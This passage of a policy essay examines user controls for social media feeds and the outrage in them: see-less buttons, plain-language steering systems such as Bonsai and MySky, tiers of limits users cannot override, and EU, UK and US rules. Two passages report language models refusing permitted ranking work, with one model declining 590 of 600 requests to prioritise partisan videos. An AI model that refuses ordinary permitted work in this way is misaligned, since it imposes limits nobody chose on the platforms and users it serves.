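WeConnect had no friends or personalised posts, and the researchers left out the most extreme material for ethical reasons. People may take more care over a feed they read every day. Ofcom trusts the differences between designs more than the exact percentages. Those differences support the advice of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, that platforms should offer controls at sign-up or after a major update instead of hiding them in menus.

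### Whether the feed follows the request

The best-known test of see-less buttons is *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. It used data from 22,722 YouTube users who had installed Mozilla's browser extension, and counted recommendations as unwanted if they were similar to a video the user had rejected. Compared with sending no feedback, pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and a dislike prevented 12%. "Don't recommend channel" prevented the most, at 43%, perhaps because it is less ambiguous. YouTube has had years to change its system since then, so these figures are not a guide to how well the buttons work now.

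Complaints of this kind have continued. In interviews for the *Bonsai* study in 2025, one participant said that asking Twitter for less of something made no difference, and another said the same of Bluesky. A third had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts, but was happy with Twitter's "not interested" button.

Plain-language requests ought to work better, since users can say what was wrong with a post. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested such requests on films in *SteerEval*. They had a language model write a short profile of a user's tastes from past ratings. Then they added a sentence asking for more or less of something and checked whether the ranking of 100 films changed as requested. The requests covered 19 genres and 75 subjects that viewers might want warnings about, such as a dog dying. For each subject, half of the 100 films contained it.

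Their measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen film with the feature ranks above a randomly chosen film without it. A value of 1 means all films with the feature come first, 0 means they all come last, and a random order would give 0.5. A successful request for more of the feature raises the AUC, and a successful request for less lowers it.

| How the system ranked the films | Change in AUC after asking for more | Change in AUC after asking for less |
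|---|---|---|
| Language model, with a sentence added to the profile | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Language model, with the whole profile rewritten | +0.059 | −0.038 |
| Embeddings, with a sentence added to the profile | +0.064 | +0.047 |
| Language model that was told which films had the feature | +0.130 | −0.168 |

With a sentence added to the profile, the language model moved 89 of the 94 features up on request and 76 down. Zhou and colleagues call this generally successful, and the average effects are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. If the AUC starts at 0.5, a change of −0.027 means that a film with the unwanted feature still outranks one without it in about 47 of 100 pairings. For films in which a dog dies, the change was −0.001, so a viewer who asked to avoid them would have noticed no difference.

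When asked for less of something, the embedding system did worse than if it had ignored the request. It represents texts as lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The researchers suspect that any mention of a subject, even "does not want", moves the user's profile closer to films about it. A social media user who asked such a system for "no angry political posts" could end up with more of them. Training may fix this. The embeddings in the Letterboxd study were trained on simulated requests that included exclusions, whereas Zhou and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model.

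The last row of the table suggests that giving the language model more information would also help. The model had only a film's title and a short description, which often don't reveal whether the dog dies. Once the researchers supplied that fact, requests for less became about six times as effective. A post usually contains more of the evidence a system needs, because the insult is in the text. A system would still have trouble with sarcasm, images, and attacks that make sense only to people who have followed the argument.

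Zhou and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, and current models would probably follow requests better. The model sometimes refused to edit a profile, especially when asked for more content involving prejudice or graphic imagery. The researchers dropped 53 subjects because the model refused or badly misread too many of the requests. A platform that uses a model like this has a limit that users can't switch off, but nobody designed that limit. It is a side effect of the model's safety training.

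### Turning a description into a feed

Bonsai, the Bluesky system that lets people describe the feed they want, avoids some of these problems by checking each post against the request. A language model first turns the user's description into editable lists of sources and of things to include or limit. The system then collects recent posts from those sources, and the model scores each one from 0 to 10. A post gets 8 to 10 if it matches something the user "strongly prefers", 1 or 2 if it matches something to "show less often", and 0 if it matches something to "never show", which removes it from the feed. Bluesky has since built its own plain-language feed builder, Attie, which The Letter Two's *Bluesky Thinks AI Can Fix What Platforms Broke on Social Media* (2026) describes.

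Engagement can still return at the last step, where the user picks a balance of relevance, recency and popularity. Bonsai calculates popularity as

popularity = likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

In an invented example, a calm post with 100 likes, 10 reposts and 5 replies scores 140, while a hostile post with 20 likes, 10 reposts and 60 replies scores 170. A user who picks a preset that favours popularity may therefore bring back some of the outrage they asked to see "less often". "Never show" is safer because it removes the post before ranking, provided the model detects it.

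The model didn't always follow users' instructions. Seven annotators judged 420 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds against the users' written instructions. They rated 70% as relevant, 16% as not relevant and 7% as posts the system should have excluded. At that rate, someone who reads 50 posts would see three or four that break their own rules. That is a good result for a prototype, but it doesn't reliably protect someone trying to avoid abuse.

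Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter something out. Several participants were pleased with the filtering. One now saw researchers' work without their politics, and another said that liking or replying to a post no longer meant asking for more like it. This second benefit matters for drift because, in a feed that ignores a user's own engagement, correcting a hostile post doesn't bring more hostile posts, as long as the user gives popularity little weight.

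Some wishes were hard to put into words, though, and others were uncomfortable to state. One participant wanted fewer posts about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt wrong writing that down when other people couldn't escape the conflict. Another disliked spelling out rules that would create an echo chamber, but admitted that their ordinary feed already was one. Written requests may therefore leave out the things that upset people most.

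Building a feed also took work. Four participants put in a lot of effort and thought it worthwhile, and five accepted their first feed with few changes. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. Ordinary users would probably have less patience than these fifteen participants, who were all regular Bluesky users and had volunteered to try a feed builder. All but one were academics.

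### Sliders for engagement and constructiveness

MySky requires less of its users because it starts with a finished feed. Researchers at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University run the project, including Jonathan Stray, who also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users on Bluesky by August 2026, according to Stray's *GreenEarth is now MySky* (2026).

*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reproduces a settings panel that shows every stage of the ranking. In it, the sliders for "engaging" and "constructive" are both set to 0.50. A third slider controls politics, and others set how much of the feed comes from followed accounts, from posts those accounts liked, and from popular posts elsewhere.

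The engaging score is ordinary predicted engagement. The constructive score rewards reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and it penalises generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*). According to the newsletter, anger can be constructive, but an angry exposé of faked safety inspections could still lose points for moral outrage while gaining them for its reasoning.

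Users can weaken this score. According to Stray's AT Protocol post *MySky*, nothing is "locked in", and turning constructiveness down gives "something closer to a conventional engagement-ranked feed". He doesn't say whether the slider goes to zero, but it may not need to. Suppose the two weights add up to 1, and take two invented posts.

| Weight on "constructive" | Calm post (engaging 0.30, constructive 0.80) | Hostile post (engaging 0.90, constructive 0.10) | Ranked first |
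|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Calm |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | Hostile |

Moving the slider slightly below the default is enough to put the hostile post on top, so a minimum setting of, say, 0.1 would do almost nothing to prevent that. To work as an integrity floor, the minimum would have to be close to the present default, which would leave users little choice.

Users can also adjust most of the other limits around a MySky feed. The feed ranks posts lower when they repeat authors or topics, which prevents monotony but not hostility. Bluesky attaches warning labels to some posts, and the digital rights group EFF explains that users can choose to show, hide or be warned about material such as extremist views. Outside groups can add labels too, and Bluesky's *Moderation and Custom Feeds* gives the example of a civil liberties organisation labelling hate speech, but these labels protect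 only people who subscribe to them. However, no MySky setting can restore a post that Bluesky has removed altogether.

MySky's default may matter more than its sliders. If its users behave like those in the Ofcom trials, most will leave both weights at 0.50 and get a calmer feed without asking for one. That benefit would come mainly from the choice of default and only indirectly from user control.

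### Satisfaction and protection

People like having controls, but they can feel in control of a feed that is as hostile as it was before. Participants in the Letterboxd study felt more in control when they could make written requests, and many Bonsai users described their feeds as empowering. Choi and Chandrasekharan built PILOT, a Bluesky feed with controls inside the feed, and report that it increased users' sense of agency and made them think more critically about what they were curating.

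In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed everyone the same posts from a fictional platform but offered only half of the participants a filter for toxic political content. People who were offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. Yet those who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had no choice did.

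Since the posts were identical, the filter can't have changed what people saw. Alqabandi and colleagues suggest that it raised expectations, so people judged the posts more strictly, or that some gave harsh ratings to "train" the algorithm. Part of the effect may be disappointment, because these people had asked for a filter and got an unfiltered feed. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers identified "similar" people, because they could randomize who was offered the filter but not who accepted it.

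Disappointment is a less convincing explanation for the follow-up experiment. People who saw only positive content rated it as more hostile than did people who saw a mix of positive and negative content. Mild criticism may stand out when nothing worse surrounds it. If so, users could still complain that the feed is hostile after a filter has removed most hostile posts, because their idea of hostility has shifted.

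Testers therefore can't use a rise in satisfaction to show that a control protects people, or an unchanged hostility rating to show that it fails. They need to measure the share of outrage content using labels that don't depend on whether the reader had a filter, and to measure any benefit to the reader by something other than the reader's opinion of the posts.

Researchers have collected that sort of evidence for feeds they assigned, but very little for feeds that users chose. Stray cites the Prosocial Ranking Challenge as showing that feeds like MySky's reduce polarization. Participants in that experiment were randomly assigned a ranker and couldn't adjust it. MySky's users seek it out and can turn the constructive part down, so those who keep it turned up may have been the least hostile to begin with. Anxiety and depression worsened in the experiment that hid toxic posts, but that result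 may not apply to user-chosen filters either. The experiment imposed its filter, and people who choose one may be those it suits.

### How many users choose more hostility

There is little evidence either way on whether users will turn their feeds up to maximum anger. The nearest figures come from Ofcom's sign-up trial, where about three quarters of participants chose "All content types". Many people object to filters in general, don't trust a platform to decide what counts as sensitive, or just want to get to the feed, so choosing that option is not the same as wanting hate or violence.

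The switches people made after browsing are a little more informative, since by then they had seen what they had chosen. Most of the 3,500 participants didn't switch, but 320 moved from the full feed to the reduced one, and 43% of them said that something had upset them. Another 111 moved the other way, and 65% of those were curious about what would change. The two rates of switching were about equal, at roughly 12% and 13%, because far more people had started with the full feed. Overall, more people moved toward protection than away from it, which raised the share with the reduced feed from about 24% to 30%.

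Curiosity is a weak reason to want hostile posts, and it may pass. A platform could make the less protected setting expire, as Threads does with users' requests, so that someone who chose it out of brief curiosity isn't still seeing hostile posts a year later.

None of this measures requests for outrage in a real feed. MySky could fill that gap by publishing how many of its users turn the constructive slider down, how far, and whether they turn it back up. But people who install a feed with such a slider are unlikely to resemble the users of X or Facebook.

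### Control as a remedy and as a burden

Supporters of user control, such as DiResta and Stray, argue that no ranking algorithm is value-free, so people should be able to see and change the priorities of their feeds. Tech and Social Cohesion adds that the divisions that matter differ between Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi, and that a designer can't decide for each city what good conversation looks like. User control also avoids the political dispute over who defines outrage, since each user defines it for themselves.

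The results support part of this. People can describe distinctions that a platform would not have guessed, and a system that checks each post against the description is usually right. For patient users who know what they want, a feed like Bonsai's is better than a button that may do nothing.

Critics answer that control makes users responsible for a problem they didn't create. They have to learn that the setting exists, work out what it does, put their wishes into words and keep the result up to date. PILOT shows how quickly this becomes hard, even with simple ingredients. It ranks posts by

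priority = −log(2 + age in hours) + the user's own weights

and lets a user add, say, 4 points to any post that mentions a chosen word. If the logarithm is a natural one, those 4 points let a post that is four and a half days old tie with a new post that lacks the word. Few people would guess that from the number 4. Choi and Chandrasekharan acknowledge the trade-off: the more a control can express, the harder it is to understand.

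The strength of the burden argument depends on how many people act. If outrage is spread evenly across users, then

average reduction = share of users who use the control × reduction for those who use it

A control that removes 80% of outrage content for the 4% of people who check their settings unprompted would cut average exposure by about 3%. If prompts led 23% of people to use it, the cut would be about 18%. Changing the default to remove only 20% would cut exposure at least as much as either, as long as more than nine in ten people left it alone. The figures for the control count everyone who checks a setting as using it, which overstates its effect. But people who see the most outrage may be the most likely to use the control, which would make it more valuable than the average indicates.

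Averages also don't show which users a control fails to help. Someone who knows that their feed makes them miserable can already act on it, but people who haven't noticed, or who would feel guilty about writing the request, get no benefit from a control, and their feeds may have drifted furthest. Users who do act may remove the attacks on their own side and leave the rest, as in Milli and colleagues' re-ranking by stated preference.

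Even if the controls worked perfectly and everyone used them, each user could change only their own feed. Hiding posts that abuse a councillor improves the user's feed, but the posts still reach other people and the councillor still gets the replies.

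## Deciding what users may not override

Only a rule that applies to other people's feeds can protect the councillor, and such a rule restricts what users who wanted those posts can see. Whoever writes an integrity floor has to decide which harms it covers, whether it applies to single posts or to the overall mix of posts in a feed, whether children get a stricter version, and who makes the final decision.

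### Harm to readers and harm to other people

Users can accept a risk of harm to themselves, but they cannot accept it on behalf of other people. If someone asks for furious posts about a football transfer and ends the evening in a bad mood, they accepted that risk. If they ask for posts threatening the referee, the harm falls on someone who did not consent. John Stuart Mill made this distinction in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not for the adult's own good.

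By that test, a limit that adults cannot switch off has to be justified mainly by harm to people other than the reader. This fits the evidence, since the experiments found only small average effects on readers.

The line between private choices and harm to others blurs because readers pass on some of the hostility they see. But almost everything people read slightly affects how they treat others, and mandatory limits on every such harm would cover most political content. The limits need a threshold based on how serious the harm is and how directly it reaches someone who never agreed to it. A threat ranks high on both measures, while a sneer at a rival party's voters ranks low unless a feed shows hundreds of them.

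### Judging a post or judging the mix

A platform can make rules about single posts, deciding whether a given post may appear, or about the mix, limiting how many posts of one kind may appear together. One joke about the other party's voters does little damage, but thirty in a feed of fifty may convince the reader that most people despise their opponents. A rule about single posts could prevent that only by banning such jokes.

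A rule about the mix of posts also does less harm when a classifier makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. A platform that excludes every flagged post from recommendations would never recommend them, while one that allows five flagged posts in every fifty would leave them out only when that allowance is full.

The weakness of such a limit is that it treats flagged posts as interchangeable. If nine compete for five places and the platform chooses by predicted engagement, the reader gets the five most provocative and may miss an exposé of faked safety inspections. The platform therefore needs another way to choose among flagged posts.

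The limit can be a fixed share of the feed or can vary with the subject. In the housing dispute, where 60% of the available posts attack one group or another, a fixed limit of 10% would make the dispute look much calmer than it is. A relative limit would only stop the ranking from raising the hostile share above 60%. That comes closer to preventing drift, because it allows the hostility already present in the available posts, but it gives no protection where nearly every post is hostile. A platform could use the relative limit by default and add a high fixed ceiling.

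### Children, and who has the last word

Mill's principle applied only to adults, and stricter limits for children are easier to defend. Such limits also burden adults, because the platform must find out who is a child. An adult who refuses to prove their age may end up with a child's feed.

The company is the obvious body to write the rules because it has the data and can act quickly. But it earns money from attention, and its owner can change the rules overnight. Lawmakers have a better claim to speak for the public, but letting them judge lawful political speech is more dangerous than letting the company do it.

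Users could also decide together. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "daily algorithm ballot", in which people vote on priorities such as local news or calmer conversation and the result shapes everyone's feed for 24 hours. It predicts low turnout and attempts to rig the vote. A floor set by ballot could also leave minorities unprotected. Milli and colleagues' re-ranking by stated preference mostly removed attacks on the user's own side, and a majority that voted according to the same preferences would protect only itself. A ballot could reasonably set the limit on the mix, but it shouldn't decide who deserves protection from threats.

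### Four tiers

Most of these choices fit into four tiers, which differ in how far a steering request can go.

| Tier | What the platform does | What a steering request can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed for everyone | Deletes the post | Nothing | A threat against a councillor |
| Visible but never recommended | Leaves the post up for followers and visitors to the author's page, but never suggests it | Nothing | A post calling the councillor's supporters parasites; engagement bait |
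| Recommended up to a limit | Suggests such posts until the mix reaches the limit | Raise their share as far as the limit | A joke that one party's voters are too stupid to read |
| Left to the user | Ranks the post as the user asks | Raise or lower it freely | Fury at a minister over faked safety inspections |

Threats belong in the top tier because withholding recommendations isn't enough. A threat against the councillor still puts the councillor in danger if only fifty followers see it. Meta's *Community Standards* forbid threatening content because it can "intimidate, exclude or silence others". Moderators still need context, since "I'll kill him if he misses another penalty" is rarely a threat. Meta also keeps some rule-breaking posts up when it considers them newsworthy, so the company can make exceptions even in this tier.

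Dehumanizing posts, which compare people to vermin, parasites or disease, are harder to place in a tier. When the target is an ethnic or religious group, large platforms usually treat them as hate speech and remove the worst. Political groups seldom get the same protection. The post calling the councillor's supporters parasites would probably stay up, and it fits the second tier because recommending it would show it to strangers, including some of the people it insults. The author loses little, since the rule restricts only how people express an opinion, and anyone can make the same complaint about the council without that word. The rule needs an exemption for quotation, because a historian citing propaganda repeats its words.

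Engagement bait is a post written mainly to collect reactions, such as one that says only "Reply if this traitor should resign". It does too little harm to justify removal. But the author gains only reach, so a platform can take away most of the reason to write the post by refusing to recommend it. A petition organiser's "share if you agree" looks similar, so moderators should check what else the post contains rather than guess the author's motive.

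Lawful but angry political posts should be sorted by their target. Anger at what somebody did belongs in the bottom tier, however fierce it is. Contempt for a whole group of citizens belongs in the third tier, because it is lawful and common and does most of its harm when there is a lot of it. Many posts contain both, and since the evidence of harm to readers is thin, doubtful cases should go in the freer of the two tiers.

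Under these rules, a user who typed "show me the other party making fools of themselves" would get much of what they asked for. Clips of politicians contradicting themselves would appear without a limit, and jokes about the party's voters would appear up to the limit. The post about parasites would appear only if the user followed its author or searched for it.

In the bottom tier, the platform still has to choose a default. Because few users change their settings, a calm default will affect more people than most floors do.

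### Limits in four real products

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) promised that users of Sora, the company's app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, could tell the feed's algorithm "exactly what you're in the mood for". It also listed material that the company might remove from the feed and from users' galleries, including hateful content, bullying, extremist propaganda, criticism of people's appearance, and low-quality engagement bait. Teenagers' accounts had a stricter filter, and on any account a steering request could only reorder the videos that remained after filtering.

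OpenAI had an advantage that Facebook and X lack, because users made every video inside its app and the company could refuse to generate harmful ones. The list applied to each video separately and did not limit the mix of videos in a feed. A long run of clips ridiculing one party's voters could have passed, unless a reviewer counted them as bullying or hate. The product closed in April 2026, and OpenAI's page has no figures on how well the list worked.

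Threads checks the request itself. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, explains that it rejects requests for more of anything "not allowed or not recommendable" and requests on subjects with too few posts. The first rule corresponds to the top two tiers. It gives Threads no reason to refuse a request for less of that content.

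Checking requests stops people who openly ask for banned material, but a harmless request such as "more local politics" can still bring up hostile posts. The limits that users can't override therefore have to cover posts as well, as Meta's recommendation rules do. Hayes also confirmed that a request can affect the feed beyond its three days. If a user engages with many of the posts it brings up, he said, that "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them. This supports one of the ways described earlier that a feed can drift, although it doesn't show that the later feed is angrier.

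Bluesky's limits that users cannot switch off apply even to feeds that other people run. An outside feed sends only a list of references to posts, and Bluesky's servers supply the posts, leaving out any that its moderators have taken down. Most of Bluesky's other limits are labels that users can adjust, so there is little between the fixed limits and free choice. The fixed limits apply only to Bluesky's own app. Another company can build an app on the same open protocol and moderate it differently.

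In 2023 Facebook let American users weaken a limit that had applied to everyone, the demotion of posts that outside fact-checkers had rated false. Users could keep the usual treatment or choose "reduce more" or "don't reduce", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Facebook alters fact-checking controls for US users*. Meta said users had asked for more say over what they saw. Harvard's Shorenstein Center objected in a voter guide, *Take control to reduce low-quality info in your social media feed*, that the setting moved responsibility for the quality of information from the platform to its users.

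Meta went further in 2025, when it began ending its fact-checking programme in the United States. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, the company would stop demoting fact-checked posts for Americans, apart from certain hoaxes, while keeping penalties in other countries. Meta could remove a limit that its users could not, and Americans who had chosen "reduce more" presumably lost that protection too.

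### Justified anger and the right to choose it

Useful anger often sounds hostile. People who expose corruption or belong to a mistreated group may generalise about those they blame in language that a classifier would flag. A rule about tone therefore falls hardest on the people with the most reason to be angry. It may also make them lonelier, as hiding toxic posts made users lonelier in the mental health experiment.

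This objection is strong against a floor that penalises moral outrage in general, such as a compulsory version of MySky's constructive score. It is weaker against the four tiers, which do not restrict anger about conduct and let followers see even posts that the platform won't recommend. It still has some force against the tiers, because a movement with few followers depends on recommendations to find more.

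Adults may also choose hostility knowingly, and some enjoy partisan insults the way others enjoy boxing. Supporters of a floor reply that amplification harms people who never chose it, because a small group's engagement can make other people's feeds angrier. But a platform could address this without changing those users' own feeds if it ranked everyone else's posts without counting reactions users made while their feeds were set to show outrage.

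Two harms would remain after that change. The people under attack would still suffer from posts that the platform showed to a willing audience. Authors who learned that insults could reach such an audience would also have a reason to write more of them, which other users would then see in replies and reposts. These harms justify the second tier and a generous limit in the third, but not forbidding people to ask for such posts.

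Supporters also argue that choices in the moment differ from the choices people would make on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives a good reason to distrust clicks, but a weaker reason to override a written request. Cheng and colleagues recommend written instructions because they expect them to make feeds follow people's "conscious goals, not just their habitual engagement".

The natural remedy for impulsive requests is to ask users again later. A platform could let a request for hostile posts expire after a day and offer to renew it. It could also let users lock in a calmer setting for a month, much as gamblers can bar themselves from a casino. Once someone has renewed the request several times over two weeks, it is hard to argue that they don't really want it. Concern for what users want on reflection therefore supports delays and expiry dates, but not a permanent limit that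 adults cannot override.

### Whether a floor would favour one side

People whose posts lose reach will suspect that the floor was meant to target them, and they may be right. A classifier can be biased even when the written rule isn't. For example, it might wrongly flag 20 of 1,000 harmless posts by one party's supporters and 60 of 1,000 by another's, perhaps because the people who labelled its training examples disliked the second party's slang. A platform can test for bias by swapping the parties' names in a post and checking whether the score changes, but this won't reveal a bias against slang.

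Even a perfect classifier can withhold more posts from one side than the other. If 50 of every 1,000 posts from one side are dehumanizing and 100 from the other are, it withholds twice as many from the second side. To equalize the totals, the platform would have to recommend 50 dehumanizing posts from the second side or suppress 50 harmless ones from the first. Either would mean treating similar posts differently. Treating them alike is easier to defend, but people who see only the totals may still call it bias.

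A platform's owner might also deliberately bias the limits that users cannot switch off. Removing those limits would not make a feed neutral because, as DiResta and Kramer argue, no ranking algorithm is value-free. But that is no reason to trust the additional judgments the company makes when it sets the limits.

Arguments from elections have the same problem. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* cites Poland's last presidential election, decided by a margin of 1.8%, as a case where manipulating feeds at the decisive moment could matter. A slightly biased limit that users cannot switch off could also tip such an election.

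A platform can enforce some rules without judging what a post argues. It can limit how many posts a feed takes from one account, reduce the reach of the most prolific accounts or stop rewarding replies to strangers. Penalising personal attacks, which Cheng and colleagues suggest, is almost as neutral, because software has to read the post but doesn't have to identify which side it is on. They also suggest showing opinions in proportion to how many users hold them, but this would depend on viewpoint, because the platform would first have to classify everybody's opinions.

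Such rules can still hurt the side with more prolific accounts, and a cap on those accounts does nothing about a vile post from someone who rarely posts. The rules work best in the third tier, where the problem is quantity. In the top two tiers, moderators have to judge a post's content, so authors need to know when the platform has limited a post and how to appeal.

### What European law requires

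None of the laws described here caps outrage in an adult's feed. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest, and it requires platforms both to offer choice and to reduce risk.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them directly in the part of the app that shows the recommendations. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must provide "at least one option" for each recommender system "which is not based on profiling", according to the text in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed normally avoids profiling.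 Letting users steer a feed isn't enough by itself to satisfy Article 38, because a feed that combines their written requests with their viewing history still uses profiling.

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over this article and won, both initially and on appeal, according to EU DisinfoLab. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* reports that the ruling required Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach and to stop switching users back. The board of EU data protection authorities adds that platforms should present both options equally, without nudging people toward the profiled feed, and should stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled feed is on (EDPB, 2025).

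Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. Article 34 lists the effects they must consider, including those on civic discourse, elections, fundamental rights and minors. It doesn't mention outrage, though a platform could examine it as a risk to civic discourse.

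The measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as quoted in Prighter's *Article 35 Mitigation of risks*, and platforms must pay particular attention to how they affect fundamental rights. Those rights include freedom of expression, so an overly restrictive floor could itself create legal problems. A recital, part of the introduction that explains the law's aims, says that platforms may need to "correct the criteria used in their recommendations", according to the copy on law firm Hannes Snellman's website. The DSA could therefore lead a platform to adopt a floor, but it initially leaves the level to the platform.

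The platform must also account for its decision. Under Article 42 of the Council of the EU (2022) text, it must publish its risk assessment and measures within three months of receiving the independent audit report, although it may leave out confidential details. Article 41 requires senior management to approve and review the risk policies at least once a year.

### Children's feeds in Britain and the United States

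Britain's Online Safety Act leads to more detailed rules, but only for children. Ofcom's *Draft consolidated Protection of Children Code for user to user services* combines feed rules already in force with some proposed additions. Services that pose enough risk should exclude from children's feeds any posts that may belong to the most harmful class, which covers pornography and the promotion of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They should exclude or give little prominence to posts in a second class, which includes abusive content, incitement to hatred and violent content.

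The rules protect every British user except those a highly effective age check has shown to be adults. They also apply to posts that might be harmful, judging by the information available, until a moderator clears them. This cautious standard will catch some harmless posts.

Even so, the code may leave out much political contempt. The Act defines abuse and incitement to hatred by reference to characteristics such as race, religion, sex and disability, but not political opinion. A post calling a party's voters parasites could therefore fall outside the limits that a child cannot switch off, unless it broke some other rule.

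One proposed addition would require services at higher risk of hateful or violent content to have a plan for crises in which such posts surge and threaten public safety. They would also have to review their response within 90 days of the start of the crisis. Under such a plan, a platform could tighten the limits that users cannot override, then relax them after a few weeks.

The UK government has also gone beyond rules for feeds. In June 2026, it announced that it would block platforms from offering services to under-16s (*Social media to be banned for under-16s*, 2026). Where the ban applies, the children's code will mainly affect 16- and 17-year-olds and adults who haven't proved their age.

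American governments have less room to impose limits on lawful speech that users cannot switch off. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It left open whether that protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A state that ordered platforms to demote lawful political contempt would face a serious constitutional challenge, but a company that adopted the same rule would be exercising its own rights.

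States have focused on children and user choice. In 2024 California and New York passed laws restricting personalised "addictive" feeds for minors unless a parent consents. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act requires controls that let users state their preferences, and it limits algorithms that ignore those preferences.

Meta has accepted further duties in a settlement with 51 attorneys general. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will get the option of a non-personalised feed and a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also maintain and improve its content protections for teenagers. A federal judge signed the judgment on August 26, 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to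 PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta has six months, until late February 2027, to make the product changes. Texas reached a separate agreement, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that most of the terms repeat state laws or features that Meta already claimed to offer, but sees value in making them enforceable. The time limit resembles an integrity floor because teenagers can't lift it themselves. But it restricts how long they scroll rather than what they see, and the announced terms set no limit on outrage.

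### When duties to offer choice and to reduce risk conflict

The conflict is clearest in a model bill drafted by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which would go further than any of these laws in making platforms honour users' choices.

| Rule | Choice the platform must offer | Risk it must reduce |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms | A feed without profiling | Systemic risks, including those to civic discourse |
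| UK children's code | On large, higher-risk services, a way to reject a post and see fewer like it | Exposure to listed kinds of harmful content |
| Meta's settlement, users under 18 | A non-personalised feed | Long and overnight use; harmful content, through existing protections |
| Knight-Georgetown model bill (proposal) | A feed consistent with stated preferences | Exploitative design aimed at minors |

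The DSA requires the platform to offer a feed without profiling and also to deal with systemic risks. Users may choose that feed even if it is riskier. A chronological feed lacks any demotion that exists only in the ranked feed's score, so someone who follows a prolific, hostile account could see more hostility after switching.

It can do both if its limits depend only on the posts. A moderator or classifier can decide whether a post calls people parasites without knowing anything about the reader, and the platform can limit the number of hostile posts in a batch of fifty in the same way. A weekly limit on the hostility each user sees is harder to reconcile with the EDPB's advice, because the platform would need to record what that person viewed.

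The model bill would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to make a feed match a user's expressed preferences. Read literally, that includes a preference for insults. A company could break this rule in one country by refusing such a request, yet might have to defend granting it in a risk assessment in another. Lawmakers could avoid the conflict by stating that no step is reasonable if it breaches a published minimum standard that applies to everyone.

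The children's rules conflict in a less obvious way. In Britain, when a child rejects a post on a large service that poses enough risk, the service should hide the post and show the child fewer like it. To show fewer, the system has to learn from the child's reactions, which is a form of personalisation. If an American teenager chooses the non-personalised feed that Meta has agreed to offer, the app can still hide a rejected post, but it can't use the rejection to choose later posts without personalising the feed again.

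## Building the limits into the ranking system

Engineers can apply a limit such as "no more than two outrage posts in twenty" to the user's request, the pool of candidate posts, the ranking score, the finished feed, or the record of behaviour from which the system learns. Where they apply it determines which kinds of drift it can stop. Most of these limits need a harm score for every post, so they can't work better than the software that produces the scores.

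### Screening the request

A ranking system can first apply a limit when it receives a user's request. Threads, for example, refuses requests for content it doesn't allow or recommend. This blocks explicit requests for banned material, including those copied from other users. It doesn't block ordinary requests such as "more local politics", and a determined user can reword a refused request until the system accepts it.

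Some language models refuse requests even when the platform hasn't told them to. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had three models reorder lists of YouTube videos. One test asked the models to prioritize partisan videos. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 produced rankings. A platform that switched models could therefore gain or lose a limit without anyone intending it. Sol's refusals are also much broader than the limits in the four tiers, which let users decide about most partisan posts.

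Instead of refusing, a platform can add its own instruction to every request. In another test, Ghasemian and colleagues told the models to broaden the range of views and rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. The test used real viewing histories, and the main results cover sessions in which people had watched mostly right-leaning videos. In YouTube's own order, conspiratorial or extreme videos made up about 20% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more. When the models only had to match the viewer's history, two of them raised the share to 35%. With the added instruction, it fell to between 10% and 15%. The instructed models were also at least as good as YouTube's order at putting relevant videos first, although they lost most of the relevance gained from personalisation alone.

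An added instruction can therefore help a good deal with little downside. But it influences a ranking without limiting how many of the targeted videos reach the top, and at least a tenth of those top places still went to videos the models had been told to rank lower.

### Keeping posts out of the pool

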